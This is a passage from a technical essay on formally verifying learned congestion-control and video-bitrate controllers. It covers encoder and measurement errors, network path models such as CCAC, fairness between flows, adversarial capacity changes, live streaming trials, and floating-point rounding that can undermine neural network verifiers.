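Only BBR lost more than one percentage point when measurements were distorted by up to 5 percent. With distortions of up to 50 percent, both learned controllers lost less than either hand-designed one, so neural networks are not especially vulnerable to bad measurements. These results come from tests, however, and a stronger adversary might cause larger losses. A small error can also affect a proof more than it affects performance. For example, if the recorded minimum latency is 5 percent too low, an idle link has a latency ratio of about 1.05, which is outside whiRL's range of 1.00 to 1.01.

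Ratios also make some requirements impossible to state. Jay and colleagues chose ratios so that Aurora would work on links with very different delays. But a latency ratio of 1.5 means 10 extra milliseconds on a 20-millisecond path and 100 on a 200-millisecond path. An operator who wants queueing delay to stay below 30 milliseconds can't express that as a condition on Aurora's input vector.

#### Histories and stale measurements

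Acknowledgements take time to return, so Aurora's history ends a few intervals before the current decision. Jay and colleagues write this delay as *d* and the history length as *k*. Their formula covers intervals *t* − (*k* + *d*) through *t* − *d*, which is *k* + 1 intervals, although their text describes *k*. An off-by-one mistake in *k* would give the input vector the wrong length and cause an immediate error, but the same mistake in *d* would only make every measurement one interval older or newer.

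whiRL's heavy-loss requirements apply only when all ten intervals in the history show heavy loss. When a link suddenly becomes overloaded, the proof therefore doesn't apply until the loss has lasted ten intervals and the measurements have reached the sender.

The history also needs values before the first measurements arrive. In whiRL's model of Pensieve, empty entries are zeros, so "no download yet" looks like a download with zero throughput that took no time. The later whiRL 2.0 proof for slow downloads assumes that all eight past downloads took at least 4 seconds each, so it doesn't cover decisions made before the history is full. Those are the decisions for the first eight chunks, or 32 seconds of video.

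#### Noise and hand-picked thresholds

The car example shows how to include measurement noise in a proof. A car on the road is at most 3 units from the centre, but the verified region extends to 3.25 because the controller acts on the measured position, which can be off by 0.25.

We can widen the toy controller's region in the same way. If measurements of *r* can be wrong by 0.1 and measurements of *g* by 0.05, the region grows to *r* between 1.9 and 3.1 and *g* between −0.06 and 0.06. The highest possible output is then −0.9 + 0.55 = −0.35, so the sender still slows down. If the error in *r* stays at 0.1, the proof holds for any error in *g* below 0.12. Unlike a robustness property, this property establishes that the action is right.

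Noise can also keep a real connection out of the region that a proof covers. whiRL's upper limit of 1.01 on the latency ratio allows the delay to exceed its minimum by 1 percent, which is 0.3 milliseconds on a 30-millisecond path. Jay and colleagues found that packet processing in their tests added around 1 millisecond of noise, which stays within 1 percent only if the minimum delay is at least 100 milliseconds. Averaging over the packets in an interval reduces the noise, but a connection on a short path could still leave the "excellent" region even with no other traffic. A connection that loses one packet in 200 could also leave it, since whiRL requires a sending ratio of exactly 1.

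Eliyahu and colleagues suggest repeating the queries with different constants, or using automated methods to find the conditions under which a property holds. For the toy controller with steady delay, the output is negative whenever *r* is above 1.3. An engineer can tell the operator that the sender slows down whenever more than 23 percent of packets are missing. This is more useful than a proof for a threshold of 2 chosen in advance.

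### Inputs that physics ties together

Pensieve receives the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks. Multiplying the two gives the chunk's size, so they can't vary independently. A four-second chunk contains about 1.2 megabits at the lowest bitrate and 17.2 at the highest. If a query gives each input its own range, it may include a chunk that took 10 seconds to download at 5 megabits per second. That chunk would contain 50 megabits, almost three times as many as the largest chunk Pensieve can request.

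A counterexample with such values cannot occur in practice. Retraining the controller to remove it has no benefit and may worsen its decisions in states that do occur. If the verifier finds no violation, including the impossible states does no harm, because the proof also covers the real ones.

This reassurance doesn't extend to comparisons between two decisions. For example, the throughput property that Zangooei and colleagues checked for Pensieve raises the measured throughput but holds the download time fixed. Suppose a 4.8-megabit chunk downloads in 2 seconds, at 2.4 megabits per second. If the throughput rises to 2.5 megabits per second and the time stays at 2 seconds, the chunk must have been 5 megabits. The original chunk would have arrived in 1.92 seconds at 2.5 megabits per second, but the query doesn't include that change in download time. A "safe" answer therefore doesn't prove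 that Pensieve responds sensibly to a faster link.

One remedy is to prove that shorter download times don't sharply lower the bitrate either. A real improvement can then be split into two steps, a change in throughput followed by a change in download time. The study counts a drop of three or more levels as a violation, so each step can lower the bitrate by at most two levels, and the two together by at most four. With only six bitrates, this is a weak guarantee. A query that changes both inputs together would be better, but it has to include their relationship.

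That relationship is a product of two variables, and most neural network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Eliyahu and colleagues kept the constraint linear by fixing one of the two inputs. With the download time fixed at 2 seconds, the possible throughputs run from 0.6 to 8.6 megabits per second, an ordinary range. The proof then applies only to downloads that take exactly 2 seconds.

The whiRL 2.0 proof gave all eight past downloads the same time in each query, so it doesn't cover a viewer whose last few chunks took 5, 7 and 6 seconds. An engineer could instead divide the download times into narrow ranges and work out the possible throughputs for each range, which would include every real state and only a few impossible ones. But dividing 4 to 15 seconds into ranges of 0.1 seconds gives 110 ranges for each of eight independent downloads, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations. The engineer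 therefore has to use wider ranges and accept more impossible states.

Inputs with only a few possible values raise a similar problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. Verification queries usually allow such an input to take any value in between. Pensieve's previous bitrate has six possible values, so an engineer can run a separate query for each. DeepRM's input grid has at least 2,400 cells when it tracks two resources and five waiting jobs, so there are too many combinations of full and empty cells to check them all.

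### Checking the encoder

The most direct check is to include the encoder in the verification query. Scaling is linear, and clipping *r* to a maximum of *c* can be written as *c* − ReLU(*c* − *r*), so both can become extra layers at the front of the neural network. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a tool that does this for scaling. The user writes the scaling into the specification, and CAISAR adds it to the neural network's file. In a test on neural networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, the verifier PyRAT returned the same results for the edited files as for the originals.

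For the toy controller, this would expose the faulty scaling. With division by 10 as the first layer and the true *r* between 2 and 3, the verifier would return a counterexample such as *r* = 2 and *g* = 0, where *y* is 0.25. If the operator also deploys the edited file, the verified and deployed scaling are the same.

This doesn't work for all of Aurora's encoder, because dividing one measurement by another isn't linear. Engineers can prove the division step separately, using ordinary software verification. For the toy controller, they would have to show that the code returns a number between 2 and 3 whenever between a third and a half of the packets arrive. The proof has to cover the actual code, including how it treats packets still in transit and intervals with no acknowledgements.

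A separate proof of the encoder doesn't depend on the neural network's weights, so it still holds after retraining as long as the encoder stays the same. But the encoder may well change. *Vancomycert*'s specification loads its scaling constants from files computed from the training data, so new data can change those constants.

Engineers can also test the deployed encoder by replaying recorded traffic through it and comparing its output with statistics computed by an independently written program. This can reveal wrong units, inverted ratios and shifted histories without a formal model of the code. The test can miss rare cases, so engineers need to add artificial ones to the recordings, such as an interval in which every packet is lost, a change of route and a connection that starts behind a full queue.

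The same recordings show how many real input vectors fall inside the region that a proof covers. If only a small share of decisions on uncongested links meet whiRL's definition of "excellent", the region is too narrow to support a claim about uncongested links. Recordings can also help engineers find input combinations to exclude from a query, but they should exclude a combination only when physics or the encoder's code rules it out, because one that is missing from the recordings may still occur after deployment.

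## Assumptions about the network the controller will face

Even if the encoder computes every input correctly, a proof over many decisions may not apply when the network does something the proof's environment model left out. The proof that the toy controller lowers its sending rate to twice the link's capacity within 24 decisions assumed a constant capacity, a single sender and a very shallow buffer, and few real links meet all three conditions.

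### When a proof carries over

Let *M* be the set of behaviours that the environment model allows, and *R* the set that the real network and controller can produce together. A behaviour here is a whole sequence of measurements and actions. The transfer rule is:

if every behaviour in *R* is also in *M*, and the property holds for every behaviour in *M*, then the property holds for every behaviour in *R*.

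The rule covers proofs but not counterexamples, because a counterexample from *M* may lie outside *R*, in which case it can never happen. If *R* contains a behaviour that *M* lacks, the proof doesn't show whether the property holds for that behaviour.

*A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (Goel, Mikek and colleagues, 2023) recommends starting with a very loose model and adding assumptions one at a time. When the solver finds a failure, an engineer judges whether it matters and, if it doesn't, adds an assumption that excludes it. The paper applies this method to the Linux load balancer, which spreads tasks across processors. One necessary assumption was that each processor shares its time fairly among its own tasks, because the load balancer can't correct unfairness there. The solver then found a real fault, in which tasks move off an overloaded processor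 and return shortly afterwards. Tasks on that processor get less than 60 percent of the running time of any other task.

Each added assumption removes some network behaviours from *M*. This is harmless if those behaviours can't occur, but engineers also exclude behaviours that no controller could handle, and these may well occur.

### The toy controller on a deep buffer

A deep buffer is enough to break the toy controller's proof. Suppose a sender transmits at 2.4 times capacity, and the buffer fills up one seventh of the way through an interval. The link drops the excess for the rest of the interval. Over the whole interval, it accepts 1.2 times what it can carry, so the sending ratio *r* is 2.4/1.2 = 2. The delay grows by a fifth of the interval's length, so the latency gradient *g* is 0.2. As shown earlier, these inputs give *y* = 0.25, so the sender speeds up while losing half its packets.

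This mistake lasts only one interval, because the delay stops growing once the buffer is full. The controller does more harm while the buffer is still filling. The link drops nothing then, so *r* = 1, and a sender at *x* times capacity adds *x* − 1 seconds of delay every second. The output, *y* = −ReLU(*r* − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(10*g* + 0.5), is 5(*x* − 1) + 0.25, so the sender speeds up more when the queue grows faster. If each decision uses fresh measurements, a sender that starts at 1.2 times capacity passes twice capacity after nine decisions. For this to happen, the buffer only has to hold slightly more than four intervals' worth of the link's output.

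On the shallow-buffered link, the same controller's sending rate provably stays below twice capacity once it has fallen to that level. That proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the kind of link this sender is using.

### The CCAC path model

Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, built a model that covers a much wider range of paths. Their tool, CCAC, checks hand-written congestion control algorithms. It treats the whole path as one queue followed by a fixed delay, with four parameters:

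- *C*, the capacity;
- *R*ₘ, the propagation delay, which is the round-trip time when no packet has to wait;
- β, the size of the buffer at the slowest link;
- *D*, the jitter bound, which is the most extra delay the path may add for reasons other than a queue at that link.

The model describes traffic with running totals. The arrival curve *A*(*t*) is the number of bytes that have reached the path by time *t*, and the service curve *S*(*t*) is the number the path has passed on. Without losses, the vertical gap between the two curves is the amount of data waiting, and the horizontal gap is how long it waits. The sender learns about *S* only after a delay of *R*ₘ, and its algorithm then determines how *A* continues.

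A perfect link that always had data to send would pass on exactly *Ct* bytes by time *t*. CCAC's path may run up to *D* seconds behind:

*C*(*t* − *D*) − *W*(*t* − *D*) ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *Ct* − *W*(*t*).

*W*(*t*) is the capacity wasted up to time *t*. The path may waste capacity only when the slowest link has no queue, and it may drop data only when that link's buffer is full.

If *C* is 1,000 packets per second, *D* is 50 milliseconds and the sender keeps the link busy from the start, the path forwards between 950 and 1,000 packets in the first second. It might forward them smoothly, or hold everything for 50 milliseconds and then release 50 packets at once. The model assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, and the solver can choose whichever service curve makes the algorithm perform worst.

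These few constraints cover many kinds of equipment, including Wi-Fi devices that group acknowledgements, rate limiters that permit short bursts and operating systems that send packets late. Arun and colleagues also proved that, if buffers are unlimited, two such paths in a row behave like a single path with the smaller of the two capacities and the sum of the two jitter bounds. For limited buffers, their proof requires the second device to be at least as fast as the first and to have room for the first one's bursts.

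CCAC deliberately excludes paths where a device that sends in bursts is followed by one with a small buffer. Such paths can exist on the internet, but they drop packets however carefully the sender behaves, so including them would make every algorithm fail. CCAC also excludes packet reordering. It keeps the capacity *C* constant within a query because no algorithm can cope with capacity that may change arbitrarily at any moment. A CCAC proof therefore doesn't cover paths with any of these behaviors.

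To make the problem manageable, CCAC checks fewer than 20 time steps, with one to three steps per propagation delay. The constraints on these coarse steps allow every behaviour of the continuous model and some extra ones, so anything proved with them also holds in the continuous model, but a counterexample might be impossible there. Arun and colleagues inspected the counterexamples by hand and always found network equipment that could produce them.

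### What CCAC found in hand-written algorithms

Classic TCP increases its congestion window steadily and halves it after a loss, a scheme called AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease). CCAC found a sequence in which the sender halves its window after one loss, then loses many more packets from the same batch of data. It treats these losses as part of the same event, so it doesn't halve the window again. But it also stops counting the lost packets as in transit, so it sends a burst to replace them. The burst overflows the buffer, and the sender halves its window a second time. The link can then run at only half its capacity, even with a buffer that holds two round trips' worth of data.

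CCAC proved that Copa uses at least half the capacity in the long run if the path has only one jittery device, the jitter bound equals the propagation delay and the buffer is unlimited. With several jittery devices in a row, Copa's throughput can fall to almost nothing. Copa slows down when its measured delay never drops close to the minimum, which happens here because the devices each empty their queues regularly, but at different times.

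BBR periodically sends faster to check for spare capacity. Using CCAC, researchers found that on a very smooth path these probes can be too small to reveal it, which leaves BBR stuck at an arbitrarily low rate. When they let BBR send at twice its calculated rate, they found no more such cases with an unlimited buffer, though they didn't prove this result in general. Facebook had independently made the same change. According to *"Solving" Congestion Control*, an overview of this research, Meta uses it for the vast majority of its user-facing traffic.

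A proof that assumes a larger *D* covers more paths, because a larger *D* allows every behaviour that a smaller one does and more, but it can guarantee less. A sender that keeps exactly *C* × *R*ₘ bytes in transit may use as little as *R*ₘ/(*R*ₘ + *D*) of the capacity. That is 80 percent if *D* is a quarter of the propagation delay, 50 percent if they are equal, and 25 percent if *D* is three times as long. Arun and colleagues suggest setting *D* to one round trip, because a sender can't react to anything faster.

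### CCmatic and the starvation theorem

*Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues, 2024) uses path models to design algorithms. In its method, CCmatic, the sender tracks every combination of capacity, buffer size and queue length that could explain what it has observed. For example, if *n* packets come back in *T* seconds, the capacity must be at least *n*/(*T* + *D*). A solver searches for a rule that turns this set of combinations into a sending rate and meets the stated requirements on every path in the model.

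The same reasoning yields limits that apply to any algorithm. On jittery paths with small buffers, an algorithm that loses only a constant number of packets per round trip needs time proportional to the capacity to find the right rate. This limit comes from what a sender can observe, so it also applies to trained neural networks.

The starvation theorem, which Arun and others published in 2022, concerns algorithms that keep queueing delay within a bound. *"Solving" Congestion Control* reports that every such algorithm designed up to then could cause starvation, in which one sender gets almost none of the capacity while another gets nearly all of it. The cause is a property these algorithms share called delay convergence, which means that their delay settles into a narrow range on a steady path. If the senders use small differences in delay to work out their rates, a little jitter can make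 two of them settle on very different rates.

In *Contracts*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) mention a later algorithm of theirs that provably avoids starvation on paths with jitter.

### Putting a neural network inside the path model

CCAC models the network path realistically, but the algorithms it verifies are simple, while whiRL verifies neural networks with almost no model of the path. Combining the two is an obvious next step, but it is difficult for several reasons.

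CCAC's solver works well only with linear constraints. Splitting each ReLU into its two cases makes a ReLU network's constraints linear, but the code around the network is still nonlinear. Aurora's inputs are ratios of measurements, and its output multiplies the current rate. Orca multiplies CUBIC's window by 4ᵃ. Arun and colleagues encountered a similar product in Copa and replaced it with a table of values. An engineer could do the same for Aurora, but the table would have to allow every value the real product can take.

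Query size is another difficulty, because a query with 20 decisions needs 20 copies of Aurora, or 960 neurons, in addition to the path's own constraints. Half of those decisions would pass before Aurora's ten-interval history contained only measurements from the modelled path. Aurora also draws its action from a distribution, and Goel and colleagues' framework, which extends CCAC's approach to other systems, doesn't support randomised algorithms. An engineer could verify the mean action instead, but the proof would apply only to a version of Aurora that always takes that action.

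Proofs for unlimited time also depend on human insight. For AIMD, Arun and colleagues guessed a region in which the window would eventually stay, then had the solver prove that the window always enters this region and never leaves it. An expert can make such a guess for AIMD because it consists of two short rules, but doing so is much harder for a trained controller with thirty inputs.

### Competing flows

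CCAC models a single sender. Arun and colleagues tried to include several senders sharing a link, but this required non-linear constraints that their solver couldn't handle. CCmatic doesn't model competing senders either. In tests, some of its algorithms shared a link almost equally, but others shared it poorly.

A sender can't tell how many others it is competing with. Suppose four senders share a 4-megabit link and each gets 1 megabit per second, which is fair. If one sender replaced three of them and transmitted at 3 megabits per second in the same pattern as the three combined, the fourth would see no difference, although its fair share would have doubled. So no condition on a single controller's input vector can express "this sender has its fair share".

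Agarwal and colleagues explain that senders get around this by following a common rule, or contract, that links each sender's rate to a signal they all observe. In classic TCP, the rate is proportional to 1/√(loss rate), so senders that measure the same loss aim for the same rate.

Learned controllers can acquire a contract without anyone choosing it. The researchers worked out the contract of Astraea, whose developers included fairness in its training reward, and found a rate roughly proportional to 13.63 minus the queueing delay in milliseconds. By this formula, a sender that crosses two busy links with 8 milliseconds of queueing at each should send nothing. Yet Mazilu and colleagues tested a flow that crossed three congested links and found that Astraea shared capacity reasonably well under conditions like those in its training. The formula was fitted to one set of conditions and the tests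 covered another, so neither result establishes how Astraea would share capacity on other networks.

Mazilu and colleagues also found that Orca's behaviour can depend on which flow starts first. They ran it against CUBIC on a 100-megabit link with a 100-millisecond round trip and a buffer holding one round trip's worth of data. When CUBIC started first, the two eventually shared the link fairly. When Orca started first, it took nearly all the bandwidth. With a buffer four times as large, an Orca flow that started second got no bandwidth at all. They explain that an Orca flow joining a full link never observes the true minimum delay or the full capacity, so it bases its decisions on the wrong values. A proof about Orca's response to a given input vector would hold in all these cases, but the outcome depends on which input vectors Orca receives.

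### Route changes and hostile traffic

A route change can alter the capacity, the propagation delay and the buffer at once. CCAC handles such changes by allowing any starting state. If an algorithm provably reaches a good state from any starting state, it also recovers after each change, as long as the next change doesn't come too soon.

The toy controller's proof is weaker because it covers only starting rates of up to three times capacity. If a sender has settled at 1.25 times capacity and the capacity halves, the sender is then at 2.5 times the new capacity, and the proof guarantees that it comes down to twice the new capacity within 24 decisions. If the capacity instead drops to a third, the sender is at 3.75 times the new capacity and the proof doesn't apply, although the controller would still slow down. The guarantee also no longer holds if the capacity changes again within those 24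 decisions.

If a proof uses a worst-case model that allows every pattern of delay up to *D*, it also covers patterns that an attacker chooses, provided that the attacker can't push the delay above *D*. The operator of a private network may be able to enforce this limit by restricting what each device sends, but nobody can enforce it on the open internet.

Chen and colleagues measured how much damage deliberately chosen network conditions can do. Besides distorting the controllers' measurements, as described earlier, they trained an adversary to vary a link's capacity between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Without further limits, the adversary jumped between the two extremes, which would defeat any controller. They therefore capped the average change per step at 48 megabits per second. They also penalised the adversary when queueing delay fell below its normal level, so that it couldn't reduce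 link use merely by making the controller more cautious.

The table compares random capacity changes under the same limits with the worst of six adversarial recordings, one aimed at each controller.

| Controller | Capacity used, random changes | Capacity used, worst recording | Recording aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | Canopy |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 83.5% | Illinois |
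| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | Vegas |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | Vegas |
| CUBIC | 94.5% | 75.7% | Vegas |
| TCP LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | Canopy |

The learned controllers lost 7 and 12 percentage points, while the hand-designed ones lost 17 to 30. TCP LP did worst partly because its designers made it give way to other traffic at the first sign of delay. Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controllers' advantage to faster adjustment, since their windows followed the changing capacity more closely.

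For four of the six controllers, the most damaging recording was one aimed at a different controller. The adversary therefore missed worse conditions within the same limits, and the worst-case losses are at least as large as those in the table. The tests also used an emulated link with a fixed delay and no competing flows.

Training Orca on adversarial recordings a fifth of the time raised its link use on one of them from 85.5 to 91.7 percent. When it was trained on adversarial recordings four fifths of the time, its link use under random changes fell from 95.6 to 33.7 percent.

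### What happened with real users

Live trials show how much a simulator can leave out. For *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues ran Puffer, a public website that streams television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several bitrate algorithms. The main results cover about 637,000 streams from 2019.

Pensieve's developers had reported improvements of 12 to 25 percent over earlier algorithms. On Puffer, Pensieve's video froze for 0.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.19 percent for BBA, a simple rule based on the state of the buffer. The trial couldn't reliably detect a difference that small. Yan and colleagues calculated that even a 20 percent difference in freezing couldn't be detected with a year of viewing per algorithm. Pensieve's picture quality was lower than BBA's, at 16.26 decibels against 16.56. This comparison is slightly unfair because Pensieve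 aims for a high bitrate, while BBA was set up to aim for measured quality.

The researchers suspect that the recordings used to develop the newer algorithms missed rare but extreme network conditions. Retraining one algorithm on recordings from Puffer itself gave similar results, so more representative recordings weren't enough to fix the problem. Replaying a recording also leaves out part of the network's response, because measured throughput depends on chunk size. The throughput recorded with one sequence of bitrates may therefore differ from what another sequence would have achieved.

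Fugu, the algorithm that did best overall, used a neural network only to predict download times and made its decisions with a conventional planning method. Its developers trained the predictor on data from Puffer's own viewers.

Even the results of a live trial may not hold in other places. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, streamed video to 11,156 paid participants in 93 countries from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. They tested Maguro and Unagi, two algorithms that were trained by reinforcement learning on Puffer recordings and had both beaten Fugu on Puffer. In the new trial, their video was frozen for more than 3.5 times as large a share of the time as Fugu's. Video streamed with BBA, which came last on Puffer, froze about as little as Fugu's.

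These results are preliminary, with only 20 hours of viewing from the Mumbai server. Sessions lasted less than three minutes on average, so problems at the start of a video probably affected the results more than they do on Puffer. But the differences are large and suggest that an algorithm can come to depend on the networks of one country's viewers. An environment model based on the same recordings could also fail to represent networks in other countries.

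In a similar case from robotics, Ivanov and colleagues formally verified neural networks in 2020 that steered a small racing car using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The real car's lidar sometimes behaved differently from the modelled one. The verification results were a good guide to safe driving where the surroundings resembled those in the model, but the proofs didn't cover the faulty readings that occurred elsewhere.

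### Checking assumptions against recorded traffic

An operator can test an environment model by checking whether it allows everything in a set of recordings. This is simple for quantities that the sender measures directly, such as loss. Capacity and jitter are harder because the sender can't observe them separately.

CCmatic's reasoning can avoid this problem. Suppose the model assumes a constant capacity and a jitter bound of 50 milliseconds. In one second of a recording, 1,050 packets come back, so the capacity must be at least 1,050/1.05 = 1,000 packets per second. In a later second, only 760 come back, although data was waiting at the slowest link throughout. By the lower limit on the service curve, the capacity is then at most 760/0.95 = 800 packets per second. No single capacity satisfies both conditions, so either the capacity changed or the jitter exceeded its bound. A run-time guard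 can check for the same contradiction.

Even if some capacity fits the recording, the model could still be wrong, because different networks can produce the same measurements. Recordings also depend on the controller that was running at the time. If a cautious controller never filled the buffer, its recordings don't show what happens when a more aggressive one fills it.

Recordings also depend on who was using the service. Hoffman and colleagues found that the share of time that Fugu's video was frozen on Puffer roughly halved between 2019 and 2025 without any retraining. They think viewers with poor connections gave up on the site. If so, recordings from the remaining viewers would make the network look better than it is for newcomers.

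Even if a proof's assumptions almost always hold, it can leave many decisions uncovered. A controller that decides every 10 milliseconds makes 8.64 million decisions a day. If the proof's assumptions hold for 99.99 percent of them, the proof does not cover the other 864. Across a thousand base stations, that comes to 864,000 decisions a day.

If decisions were independent, about 30,000 without a violation would support the 99.99 percent figure with 95 percent confidence. The controller makes that many in five minutes. But network conditions persist from one decision to the next, so five minutes without a violation provide far less evidence than this calculation implies. The operator needs recordings from many days and places, including busy periods and equipment failures.

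It also matters how the exceptions are spread out. The 864 decisions could be isolated or form a single 8.64-second stretch during a failure, when the controller's behaviour may matter most. If the proof covers five consecutive decisions, each isolated exception affects up to five overlapping sequences, so the proof might not apply to as many as 4,320 sequences.

Whether a proof applies again after an exception depends on its starting condition. The whiRL 2.0 proof that Aurora eventually cuts its rate under heavy loss allows any starting state, so it applies again as soon as its assumptions hold. The toy controller's 24-decision guarantee applies again only if the sender is sending at no more than three times the link's capacity at that point.

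## Differences between the verified model and the running code

A proof may cover a different neural network from the one that runs, even when the communication network behaves as the proof assumes. Researchers have often retrained a controller in a form their verification tools could handle. Deployed code also rounds numbers that most proofs treat as exact.

### Stand-ins for the original controller

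At least three neural networks share the name Aurora. The original, described in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons with hyperbolic tangent activations. whiRL's developers verified a retrained version that uses ReLUs instead. The version that Zangooei and colleagues verified has nine inputs instead of thirty, but its three layers of 128 neurons give it more than twenty times as many weights as the original.

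A proof about one of these substitute networks shows only that a neural network trained for the same task can satisfy the property, not that the original network does.

The change of activation function probably matters most for extreme inputs. The hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, so the original's output levels off as loss grows, while a ReLU version's output can keep changing. whiRL's heavy-loss queries cover every sending ratio from 2 upwards, so they include the inputs where the two versions are likely to differ most. Counterexamples, like proofs, don't automatically carry over from the ReLU version to the original, but an engineer can quickly test one on the original.

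Replacing the hyperbolic tangent is less necessary than it was in 2021 because alpha-beta-CROWN can bound the function between straight lines. An engineer could now run queries on the original weights directly, although the looser bounds might leave more of them undecided.

Another substitution removes randomness from the choice of bitrate. Pensieve's neural network outputs a probability for each of its six bitrates. whiRL's developers trained a version that always takes the most probable one, which Zangooei and colleagues describe as common practice in deployment. If a player instead draws a bitrate at random according to these probabilities, the most probable one might have only a 17 percent chance of being chosen, and a proof about it would cover few of the player's actual choices.

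Aurora draws its action from a distribution, and the proofs concern the mean of that distribution. Suppose the toy controller did the same, with Aurora's standard deviation of 0.5. Under heavy loss its mean is provably −0.7 or lower, but at −0.7 it would still speed up in about 8 percent of decisions. If a proof showed only that the mean was below zero, the controller could speed up in close to half of them.

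### Sums that depend on their order

Most neural network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can't represent every whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

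(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. Every neuron computes a sum of this kind. Different software libraries and processors add the terms in different orders, and parallel hardware may change the order between runs.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output that exact arithmetic would give. A practically sound verifier correctly bounds every output that the deployed hardware can produce.

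They proved that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for a plain sum of known numbers. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic and adds the numbers above in the second order. No rounding occurs, so its result is exactly 1, the correct value in exact arithmetic, but hardware that adds them in the first order returns 0.

Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the hardware always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that gives the lowest or highest possible result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

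They also tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, MIPVerify and β-CROWN, a core method of alpha-beta-CROWN. They altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the arithmetic of the machine running it. The altered versions classified about 98 percent of images correctly in some environments and almost none in others. One version switched between these results when they changed only the number of images that a graphics processor handled at once.

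| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|
| numerical precision | 0 of 8 |
| order of addition, easy to detect | 8 of 8 |
| order of addition, harder | 4 of 8 |
| order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 |

Szász and colleagues consider the four successes in the third row lucky because those methods don't guarantee them. None of the environments they tried triggered the hardest version of the fault, so it remains theoretical.

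Somebody has to build such a neural network deliberately, so these results don't show how often rounding invalidates an ordinary proof. They matter most to an operator who buys a trained controller and cannot control how the supplier chose its weights.

### How much ordinary rounding matters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect on ordinary neural networks as well as altered ones. The method studied uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how fast outputs can change. If the input moves by at most ε, the gap between the highest output and any other changes by at most *L*ε, so a gap larger than *L*ε guarantees that the decision stays the same.

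Murray took a certifier based on this rule that its developers had formally verified, and looked for certificates that would not hold under floating-point execution. He found some for all three image classifiers he tried.

| Format of the running neural network | Input changes that broke a certificate |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

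The 32-bit changes are too small to matter in practice. Murray found no false certificates when he searched around ordinary test images at the much larger distances normally used to certify these classifiers. The 16-bit changes are more concerning because they are about as large as the 0.001 to 0.01 changes in diffRL's queries. A controller's figures could be different, but an operator can't assume that 16-bit rounding is negligible.

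The results were also worse when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but between 0.25 and 7.9 percent of their certificates for ordinary test images were now provably false. The certifier couldn't detect the change because the alterations almost cancelled out in exact arithmetic.

His remedy is to subtract a bound on the rounding error. The new certifier accepts an input only if

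computed gap − *L*ε − *E* > 0,

where *E* covers the rounding error at that input and at every input within distance ε. The bound holds whatever order the hardware adds the terms in, so there is no need to find the worst order. It does assume that the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way.

With the extra term, fewer inputs are certified. The share fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent for a classifier of handwritten digits, but from 46 to 19 percent for one that recognises objects in small colour photographs. Comparing the 32-bit network with a 64-bit run before deployment gave a tighter error bound, which raised the photograph classifier's share back up to 33 percent.

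Network controllers may do better than the photograph classifier. Murray also certified classifiers for a physics task whose 28 numerical inputs resemble a controller's input vector more than an image does. The drop was 0.4 percentage points with layers of 128 neurons and 5.9 points with layers of 1,024. Preparing a model took between a few seconds and about three minutes, and each input then took a few milliseconds.

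The method certified nothing for 16-bit execution. It also excludes networks that use the hyperbolic tangent, including the original Aurora, because computing that function introduces its own rounding errors. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

### Verifying the code as software

A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers can analyze C code, including its floating-point operations, which removes the need for a separate argument about rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers on 912 small programs with known correct verdicts. The programs ranged from single activation functions to neural networks with 170,000 parameters.

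On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong verdict for 3 percent, and no verdict for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

The results were worst for complete neural networks. One group of 296 programs contained controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons each, similar in size to Pensieve. CBMC solved 80 of these programs and the other seven verifiers solved none. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program, so longer runs might solve more. For now, an engineer could use these tools to check a single layer or activation function, but not to replace a neural network verifier.

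Working with C code also reveals details that a model file doesn't specify. ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, stores the weights and layers but not the exact order of the arithmetic, so two programs can load the same file and compute slightly different outputs. The C language doesn't specify the exact results of functions such as the hyperbolic tangent either, so these can differ between math libraries.

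Manino and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they translated existing benchmarks from ONNX into C. For 2 of 208 violated properties, the known counterexamples no longer caused a violation. They had no comparable way to check whether the properties reported as safe were still safe in C.

### Margins

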